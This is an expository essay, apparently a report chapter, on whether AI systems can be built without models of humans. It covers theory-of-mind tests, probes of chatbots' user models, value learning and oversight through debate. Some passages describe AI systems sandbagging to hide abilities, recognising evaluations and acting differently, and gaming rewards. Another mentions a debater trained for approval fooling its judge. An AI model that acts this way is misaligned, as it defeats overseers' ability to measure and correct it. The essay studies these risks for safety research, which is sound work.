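The story of Tom and his keys follows the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists introduced in 1985 to test children. Another common task concerns the contents of a container. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. Anyone who keeps track of Sam's belief will say that she expects chocolate.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of both types to 11 language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either language models had developed theory of mind without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks don't measure theory of mind.

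Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had already replied to an early version of the study in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman changed small details of the stories. In one variation, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had answered the original correctly, but in this version it still predicted that she would believe the label.

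Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) later questioned what these failures meant. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, they altered the stories step by step to find where models went wrong. The models often missed that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about containers and still reason well about beliefs. People also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models did.

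Ullman and two colleagues returned to the dispute in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They argue that researchers have been asking two different questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same computation. For example, a program could answer multiplication problems from a stored table and score higher as its owner added the missing entries, without ever learning to multiply.

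This distinction matters less to a developer who wants a system that cannot predict people. A system that predicted its inspectors from a stored table would still be predicting them. The same goes for a model that, as Sahin and colleagues found, tracks false beliefs largely with general-purpose parts.

Newer models do much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. All of them got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes.

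The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. The models solved most of these but did badly on two. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers think the right answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene, presumably because Adu would see the flower as soon as he came in. They think the models have improved since 2023 because they find correct answers more reliably, and doubt that the models have learned a new way to reason about minds.

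### What a wrong answer leaves open

One example shows how easily a tester could miss the ability. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude said Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. If the researchers had stopped at the first answer, they would have recorded a failure.

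A prompt that draws out an ability in one model may not do so in another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, looked for questions that would reveal whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Questions they chose because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. Questions that detected the ability to model humans in last year's systems might therefore miss it in this year's.

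A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To hide an ability to model humans, it would need some idea of what the testers hoped to see, which would require using that ability. A system that models humans very well could deliberately give the same wrong answers as one that can't model them at all. So failure on a behavioural test is weakest as evidence of absence in the most capable systems, which are the ones the proposals are about.

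### Models that recognise a test

A system has to recognise a test before it can fail it on purpose. Language models have learned to recognise tests, apparently without anyone trying to teach them. Li and colleagues trace the first reports to Claude 3 Opus, which in 2024 suggested during a task that a sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Reinforcement learning meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 also led it to reason about how people were testing it.

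Developers now report such behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that used scenarios such as blackmail. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also knew this when it didn't say so. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

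These counts miss any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of them. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores show how well the models can recognize tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

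Recognising a test doesn't require much understanding of psychology, because tests tend to share a format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning that probes for this ability may be responding to the format alone. But the format reflects the habits of the people who write tests, so an AI system that has learned the format has at least a statistical model of its overseers.

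The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. At least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's output so often included the claim that it was in a test.

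### Reading a model's picture of its user

If a system's answers can't be trusted, a developer can try to read its internal activity with a probe. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to find out what a Llama 2 chatbot had inferred about the person using it. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the network's activity at the last word. In each layer, this activity is a list of 5,120 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂₀.

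For each category, such as "older adult", a probe gives every number a weight and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)),

where p is the probability that the user belongs to that category. Training adjusts the weights, w, until p is high for older adults and low for everyone else. The chatbot itself doesn't change. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

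They then tested the probes on 19 real people and found that accuracy improved as a conversation went on. The probes' mistakes about a person sometimes matched the chatbot's. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

Two 2026 studies used conversations closer to everyday use. The table gives their results as F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

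| Study | Conversations | What the probes had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Written by language models | The imaginary user's assigned traits | 94% to 98% correct |
| Chen and colleagues | 19 real users, after six turns | The user's real traits | 78% correct |
| Holmov and colleagues, probes trained on explicit statements | Natural | What the model believed about the user | F1 of 0.39 to 0.43 |
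| Holmov and colleagues, probes trained on natural conversations | Natural | What the model believed about the user | F1 of 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real participants | The user's real traits | F1 of about 0.40 at best, or 0.70 with two equal groups |

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It based one set of probes on the method of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), in which users introduce themselves at the start of a conversation. It trained these probes on prompts that stated a fact about the user outright, and they scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts. They did badly on natural conversations, although other probes could read much more from the same models. Someone using only the first set might have concluded that the models formed hardly any picture of their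 users.

The low scores in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) are compatible with this. Their probes had to predict what participants had reported about themselves, whereas Holmov and colleagues predicted what the model would say about the user if asked. A model can form a definite but mistaken picture of a person, as it did of the man who was offered dresses. A check that compared probes only with the facts would miss such a picture.

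### What a probe can miss

High accuracy doesn't prove that a language model has inferred anything about the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on short sequences of characters or words from the conversations that Chen and colleagues had used. These classifiers used no information from inside a language model, yet they were right 92% to 98% of the time because the imaginary users' words revealed the answers. Garg concludes that the original accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

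Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a different experiment, in which they altered the chatbot's internal activity to suggest a poorer user. The chatbot had been offering direct flights to Hawaii, but after the change it answered that there were none, so it was using information about the user's wealth. Information that a probe can detect doesn't always affect the output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified whether a message was signed with a man's or a woman's name 72% of the time, but the name had no effect on what the model wrote.

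Showing that a model has no such representation is harder still. For example, researchers trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then used a simple probe to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was right 74% of the time. Garg got 80% using only who had placed each disc, ignoring any later changes of colour. By this measure, the network didn't seem to be keeping track of the board.

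Other researchers then labelled the squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, the same simple kind of probe was right 99% of the time. The network had been tracking the board all along, but in terms that the earlier probe wasn't trained to detect.

Nobody knows how an advanced system would represent an inspector's patience. To train a probe to detect that representation, a developer would need examples labelled with the right categories, but the system might classify people in ways that no psychologist has thought of. If the probe found nothing, that would be evidence only against the kind of representation it was trained to detect, and only in the layers and situations the developer had tested.

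### Measuring information about people

Garrabrant has suggested a check that wouldn't depend on choosing a trait in advance. In his conversation with Shah, he imagined overseers who can see only some features of a system's internal workings. He expected that they might be able to determine little more than whether the system shares information with human behavior.

Because plain mutual information also counts shared knowledge of physics, a listener proposed conditioning on physics and other background facts, which means counting only what the system reveals about people beyond what those facts already reveal. If S is the system's internal state, V an inspector's verdict and B the background facts, the quantity is

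I(S; V | B) = H(V | B) − H(V | S, B).

Here H(V | B) is the uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, for someone who has the background facts. H(V | S, B) is the uncertainty left when that person can also see the system's state.

Suppose that half of all bridge designs are sound, and that an inspector misjudges one sound design in ten and one unsound design in ten. One system calculates loads and always knows whether a design is sound. Its state shares 0.53 bits with the inspector's verdict, which might look suspicious. But for someone who already knows whether the design is sound, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits with or without the system's state, so the conditional information is

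0.47 − 0.47 = 0.

Another system has also learned which designs the inspector will misjudge. Its state removes all the remaining uncertainty, so the conditional information is

0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits.

The correction distinguishes a system that models engineering from one that models inspectors, which plain mutual information doesn't do cleanly. However, the result depends on what counts as background. If the developer leaves out some engineering knowledge that the system and the inspector share, a system that doesn't model the inspector will seem to. If the background includes the fact that the inspector's attention lapses after an hour, the check will miss some of the knowledge it was meant to detect. In the extreme case, a background containing a complete physical description of the inspector would predict every verdict, so the conditional information would be zero for any system.

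Garg handles a smaller version of this problem by comparing each probe with a "floor", which is how well a chosen set of simple facts predicts the answer. Researchers are supposed to choose those facts before they see the scores. This opens their choice to criticism, but it doesn't determine which facts are the right ones.

Even with an agreed background, the quantity is as impossible to calculate for a real system as plain mutual information, because the formula requires the probability of every combination of state, verdict and facts. A developer could not estimate these probabilities by showing the system 1,000 designs and recording its state each time, because there are far too many possible states. One layer of the Llama 2 chatbot has 5,120 numbers, so even if the developer recorded only whether each number was high or low, there would be 2⁵¹²⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴¹.

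The 1,000 designs would almost certainly produce 1,000 different states, each paired with a single verdict, so every state in the developer's records would seem to determine the verdict perfectly. The estimate would be as high as possible even if the states were random noise.

The practical alternative is to train one classifier to predict verdicts from the background facts, and another to predict them from the facts and the system's state. If the second does better on new designs, and the first has made full use of the facts, the system holds at least enough information about the inspector to account for the improvement. But the second classifier is a probe, so if it does no better, the information may still be there in a form it can't decode.

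## What is lost for learning values and following instructions

Even a system that certifiably had no model of humans would still need to be told what to do. In a comment on the 2019 post, Shah argued that the disadvantage of leaving out human models is greatest here, because a system is useful only to the extent that it has information about what people want.

### How many bits it takes

Shah starts from the set of all behaviours or goals a system could have, very few of which people would want. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set, so singling out one behaviour in a million takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A general preference for plans that change little, other things being equal, supplies only a few bits.

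On this view, the most useful systems will be the ones that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want must understand people very well, and can therefore model them, perhaps implicitly. So a developer who rules out human models must accept fewer bits and a less useful system. Shah compared Siri, Apple's phone assistant, which in 2019 probably followed fixed rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

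Each bit halves the possibilities if it adds something new, but the step from having the bits to understanding people is weaker. A bridge with 1,000 yes-or-no design choices has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, but people don't have to supply 1,000 bits. They can state the span, the load and the budget, and physics rules out nearly all the designs that remain. The bits that do come from people can also be written into a fixed specification, which the system satisfies without predicting anyone.

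OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a small case in which researchers tried both routes. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. In one version, a person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one closer to a backflip. The system built a model of these judgements and trained itself to score well on it. This took about 900 judgements, each worth at most one bit, and less than an hour of the person's time. In the other version, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the reward:

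b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s),

where b is how fast the robot rolls backwards, h is its height, v measures how hard its joints are working, and s is how fast it slides backwards.

Nothing in the formula refers to a person, and the robot learned to flip. But OpenAI found the result much less elegant than the one trained on human judgements. The evaluator could recognise a graceful backflip without being able to define one. (Approval had its own weakness: another robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.)

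Shah's argument is therefore strongest for wishes that nobody can write down. According to Lambert, developers of language models collect preference data because they can't write a precise formula for a good answer. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected a limit on how useful they could be.

### Inferring a preference from choices

If people can't write down what they want, a system might infer it from what they do. This is value learning, and its best-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. To do this, it needs a model of how people act on what they want, including the mistakes they make.

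Consider a woman who eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A system has no prior idea which she prefers, and assumes that on any visit she has a one in five chance of picking the place she likes less. If she prefers doughnuts, the probability of her three choices is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If she prefers the café, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that she prefers doughnuts is then

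0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.80.

Raising the error rate to two in five lowers this to 0.60, but doughnuts remain the likelier preference at any rate below one half.

The conclusion changes if the system allows for temptation. Say that both doughnut visits happened when her route took her past the shop's door, and that someone who prefers the café gives in there seven times in ten. The probability of her choices if she prefers the café is now 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392. If the figure for a doughnut lover is still 0.128, the probability that she prefers the café is

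0.392 / (0.392 + 0.128) ≈ 0.75.

The choices are the same, and only the assumption about her mistakes has changed.

This is a simplified version of a case from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). The diner in that paper discounts the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, the diner prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). Someone who discounts like this can set out for the café and still stop for doughnuts on the way.

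From three outings, two of which ended with the diner eating doughnuts, their system gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for such inconsistency concluded that the diner preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The researchers also showed 120 people evidence that the diner liked the café, then asked them to explain similar walks. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the best explanations.

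Evans and colleagues point out that a system can predict someone's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value. For example, a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit is easy to predict, yet a system that took each cigarette as evidence of a preference for smoking would keep buying them cigarettes.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation isn't enough to work out what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could make any reward function fit by pairing it with a suitable planner.

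Four explanations of the diner's behaviour, for example, predict every choice equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Mostly the café | Sensibly, but she gives in to temptation |
| Exactly what she does each time | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what she does each time | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule |

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest available, because each adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The opposite reverses both what she wants and her planner, and the two changes cancel out, so it predicts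 the same behaviour. A system that adopted it would pursue the reverse of what she wants.

The result depends on measuring program length in a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than the trivial ones is a conjecture. To support this conjecture, the paper describes how much detail a sensible explanation needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

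The paper leaves room for value learning but argues that it needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. Anyone who wanted a system to learn values would have to supply these assumptions, which are themselves information about people.

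*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a person who is still finding out how to get what they want. An observer that assumes only that the person's average shortfall eventually vanishes can identify their favourite action in each situation, but can't learn anything general about how they rank the others. To learn more, it has to assume more about how the person makes mistakes.

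### When the human model is wrong

The most common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for them and β is how reliably they choose well. With two options, this gives the formula that reward models for chatbots use to score pairs of answers.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and measured how well a system could infer their goals. When the system assumed that their mistakes were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In the diner example, if she actually prefers the café, the first calculation gives that a probability of only 0.20, whereas a system that inferred nothing would have stayed at 0.50.

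In the same simulations, though, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise. A bias can also be informative if the system models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, or two bits of information, a short-sighted driver's behaviour revealed about one bit. A driver who planned further ahead revealed almost nothing, because the best plan was to merge in much the same way whatever the driver wanted.

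Researchers disagree about how quickly errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first showed that a tiny error in the human model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values. But their example requires a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe. Under milder assumptions, they proved that

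average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c measures how sharply the person's behaviour distinguishes one set of values from another. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the values. Tests with simulated biases and with real people's play in a Moon-landing game fitted this more hopeful picture.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that the milder assumptions may not hold in practice, and that a small numerical gap can hide a large disagreement. For example, scores of +0.001 and −0.001 are close but lead to opposite actions. They compared sets of values by how they rank possible behaviours, and proved that by this measure almost any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can make the inferred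 values nearly unrelated to the real ones.

Suppose, for example, that a system assumes people value a reward next year at 90% of its value today. A deal that trades 90 points now for 100 next year is then worth nothing, so the system can include any number of such deals in a person's values without changing its predictions. If the true figure is 91%, each deal is worth one point, and a million of them would outweigh everything the person cares about. A wrong β is harmless by comparison because it leaves the ranking unchanged, as the diner's first two error rates did.

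These proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often it will. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the values a system may consider could avoid some of the problem, as long as the true values are still allowed. But more data alone can't remove the error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems that see only part of a situation and have to estimate the rest. Mistakes in those estimates add to the error in the inferred values, separately from the error caused by having too few comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour, however much psychology goes into it.

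So value learning needs a good human model, and a poor one can be worse than none. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to model humans very well or not at all. The advice goes a little too far, since the simulations suggest that a roughly correct account of people's biases can help. But a developer who filtered out most of what a system could learn about people, then asked it to infer their values from the rest, would probably get a system that still models people, but too poorly to learn what they value.

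The forum post *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* argues that any system able to do science must already notice when a theory is being applied outside the conditions where it works. It could treat its imperfect model of human preferences the same way, and avoid actions whose results people might judge in ways it can't predict. The post acknowledges that current deep learning offers no known way to do all this. Under this proposal, the system would also keep studying people so that it could safely do more, and someone worried about manipulation would want to prevent that.

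### Writing the task down

The alternative is for people to specify the goals themselves. This works for theorems, because a checker can verify a proof without any information about why people want it. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that elsewhere, explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game whose score was clearly specified but didn't capture what people wanted. A bug let an AI score more by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

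A specification for a transit system might cover travel time, reliability and cost but omit noise at night. A system without a human model has no reason to look for the omission, so a person has to find it. People can add a clause for each gap they find, but a rule against noisy trains after 11 p.m. also reveals when residents sleep. Several thousand such clauses would contain a lot of information about people, which a capable system might learn from. Fixed specifications are a good answer to Shah when they are short, but the answer weakens as they get longer.

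Narrow tasks require little information about what people want. For example, a system would need almost no information about patients to search for a molecule that binds to a certain protein. Without the ability to model humans, it couldn't help predict whether those patients would rather take a daily pill or have a monthly injection, but doctors could answer that question themselves. Management, teaching and most legal work may have no useful part that can be separated from questions about people in this way.

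### Limiting side effects

A designer could also leave much of the specification out and penalise the system for changing things. For example, a robot might earn 10 points for fetching tea. The direct route breaks a vase, and a longer route loses one point for the extra time. If the robot loses five points for each broken object, the direct route scores 5 and the longer one scores 9, so the robot avoids the vase. If the penalty instead depends on how much air the robot moves, the longer route counts as more disruptive.

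One reader of the 2019 post objected that the choice of what to count depends on human categories. Another went further and argued that most safety methods described as free of human models need at least a partial specification of human preferences, and therefore a partial model of humans. In another comment, a reader suggested that even a rule against injuring people may require a robot to predict which human actions will lead to injury.

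The earlier reply, that only hazardous traces of humanity matter, is convincing for vases. A robot penalised five points per broken vase learns something about what people value but nothing about what they fail to notice. The reply is less convincing for side effects that happen in people's minds, such as frightening a child or losing a customer's trust, because a system can hardly measure these without modelling people.

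Shah complained instead that a limit on side effects supplies only a few bits of information. The robot can learn from it what to leave alone, but not that anyone wants tea. He also suspected that a limit strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would keep the system from ever doing anything. In the example, a robot that lost 11 points for any change at all would do best by standing still.

He was more hopeful about learning from the state of the world. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care to walk round it, so the room contains information about which changes they would mind. This approach provides many more bits of information than a general limit does, but it works by inferring what people want from what they have done, which again requires modelling humans.

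### What people leave unsaid

Instructions in ordinary language are short because the listener fills in the rest. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome probably doesn't want two nights in an airport, and wouldn't think to say so.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of "the rest" a language model already has. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. That program may be shorter if it can use a trained model, and the difference in length is the information the model contains about the task. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit.

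One of their tests was following instructions. With an untrained version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, no program they tried scored above 26.6%. With the pre-trained version, the best score was 68.5%, which took a program of about 25 million bits, or three megabytes. With the post-trained version, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Part of this last drop in program length may be because post-training had included data for this test.

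This fits Shah's view that instructions work because the system already has most of the bits. It doesn't show that those bits are about people, because the untrained network also lacked English. The test also uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure whether a model notices what a user has left out.

Two experiments described earlier come closer. Models became worse at understanding implied meaning when Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off units chosen for theory of mind, though switching off other units caused most of the same decline. Models also stopped keeping secrets after Tang and Khanna trained them to ignore pressure from users. Each study took only a modest step toward removing a model's picture of its user, but that step made the model worse at responding to what people meant.

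A model can also correctly learn what one group of people prefers and miss what another group intended. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise articles using 60,000 human judgements, and told the people comparing the summaries to check for accuracy. They preferred sentences copied straight from the article, which are always accurate, so the model learned to copy rather than write the summaries its designers wanted.

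People usually correct such misunderstandings, and a system can learn from those corrections. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison between what a robot was doing and what the person changed it to, without assuming that the correction was perfect. What people did after stepping in helped reveal their goal, and the moments before helped predict when they would step in. The method also worked on people it had not been trained on, although the researchers tested only these predictions and didn't use them to control a robot.

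A system that can forecast when someone will intervene has a model of its overseer, which is the kind of human model the safety proposals are most meant to withhold. A developer could instead have the system add each correction to its specification as a literal rule. After being corrected for booking two nights in an airport, the system would stop doing that, but it might book a flight that lands at three in the morning on the next trip because it hadn't inferred the preference behind the correction.

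## What is lost for oversight, and whether a restricted system would be worth building

People can correct a system's mistakes only if someone notices them. When the system's work is too hard for people to judge alone, they may need other AI systems to help find its faults. Debate and iterated amplification are two well-known plans for this, and both usually train AI systems on human judgement.

### Debate and amplification

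In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI system. If one debater says that an alloy will survive at 600°C, the other only has to point to a test in which it cracked at 550°C. The hope is that a judge who could not have designed the alloy can still follow the dispute, and that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that this hope would fail if the debater with the false answer believed it, because it might then argue as well as its opponent.

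Hubinger describes the simplest form of iterated amplification. A person answers a question with help from an AI model, perhaps by splitting it into five smaller questions and asking the model each one. Developers train the model to imitate the answers the two produce together, then give the person the improved model and repeat. In the second round, each answer in effect draws on 25 smaller answers, and in the third round, 125. The method could fail on problems that people can't split up, such as ones that need a flash of insight.

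Debate and amplification both make it hard to keep an AI from learning to model humans. A debater learns what persuades a judge, and an amplified model learns how people break down problems. Developers could also train the amplified model to win a person's approval, but Hubinger warns that this would directly reward the model for fooling that person.

Garrabrant nevertheless considers amplification one of the best plans available. He thinks there may be a general method of solving problems that isn't specific to humans, and that people could pass it on without revealing much about themselves. If so, amplification should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of people. A listener to his conversation with Shah objected that people would leak information about themselves even while solving equations. Garrabrant agreed, but hoped a system could do something very useful before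 the leaks mattered.

### Judging the result or the reasoning

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes feedback on a system's final output (outcome feedback) from feedback on each intermediate step (process feedback). Suppose a system proposes a new battery material. A laboratory's measurement of how much charge the material holds is outcome feedback, and it contains almost no information about people. If a chemist also reads the system's reasoning and marks the fourth step as unconvincing, that is process feedback, and the system learns something about what convinces the chemist.

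Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. Garrabrant replied that overseeing a system gives it a lot of information about people, even when the task is pure physics. Shah came to accept this. He said that results can be nearly independent of people, but nobody has a correct, human-independent way to judge reasoning, so feedback on reasoning carries information about whoever gives it. Garrabrant thought he agreed but wasn't certain.

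Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a sales or marketing system. He made these figures up, but both could describe the same amount of feedback. If a physics task carries 100 units of information about people, 900 units of feedback bring the total to 1,000. If a marketing task carries 90,000 units, the same 900 add 1%. Process feedback therefore makes the most difference to the systems that could otherwise have the weakest human models.

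An experiment from 2023 gives a sense of how much information is involved. As *FindTheFlaws* (2025) recounts, researchers released 800,000 human labels that marked single steps in mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. A model trained with this kind of feedback solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than one trained on outcomes. Each label carries at most one bit, most of it about mathematics. If the labellers were wrong 2% of the time, someone who already knew the mathematics would still be uncertain about each label by

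−(0.02 log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits.

Together, the 800,000 labels could then carry at most about 113,000 bits about the labellers' mistakes. A system would need far fewer bits if the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as labellers missing errors near the end of long solutions.

Process feedback doesn't always have to come from people. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) says that judging each step may require human experts or formal verification, and AlphaProof learned with a program that checks every line of a proof. In formal mathematics, such a program can check whether reasoning is valid, but it can't determine whether the design for a chemical plant has a purpose that the plant's owners would object to.

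Outcome feedback can also improve reasoning indirectly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that read a worked solution, reason about it and give a verdict, and are rewarded based only on the verdict. If a model's reasoning contains 0.8 bits of information about whether the solution is right, and knowing which steps are valid would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about that, then the reasoning must contain at least 0.7 bits about which steps are valid.

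This result applies when the steps largely determine the outcome, as they do in mathematics. It doesn't ensure that people can follow the reasoning or that the model has no other aims. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that models trained only on outcomes can rely on memorised patterns and superficial cues, but also that process feedback can make reasoning needlessly long.

A developer who uses only outcome feedback risks getting a system whose reasoning nobody guided or understands. With process feedback, people guide the reasoning, but the system may learn to shape it to satisfy them. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was worse and wanted researchers to study both routes, partly because they know so little about the route without human models that it might turn out safer than it looks. Shah became slightly more interested in that route because process feedback might add an unnecessary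 risk, but still wouldn't put resources into it.

Overseers could also read a system's reasoning without using what they find as feedback. This would keep their judgement out of training, though some of it would still enter the process each time they rejected a system and built another. They would also lose the chance to correct bad reasoning early.

### What a system needs to know about its reader

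A system's work can be easy to check but very hard to explain. Independent mathematicians used computers to check all of the roughly 17 million lines in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a person reading one line a second, nonstop, would need 197 days. To explain such a proof, someone has to choose the ideas that matter and decide which steps the reader can fill in. Most engineers couldn't follow an explanation that suits a number theorist, and a system without a model of humans would have little basis for deciding how to explain the proof to each of them.

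Designers can supply some facts about readers as fixed rules. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit the researchers chose to keep people's attention. The debaters had no information about what a judge already believed.

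Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the sessions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group finished about nine points higher, but its gain of 16 points probably overstates the advantage of debate because it started lower.

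This is useful evidence that a debater can help people without knowing anything about them individually. But Claude had learned from text how to address people in general, so the experiment doesn't show how well a debater without that knowledge would do. Developers also can't assume that a weaker AI judge can replace a person. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

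A good objection may require less knowledge of the reader than a full explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system solve programming and logic problems, another act as a critic and assess the solutions, and a weaker one judge them. Compared with letting the first system defend its work unopposed, including the critic made the judge more accurate in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

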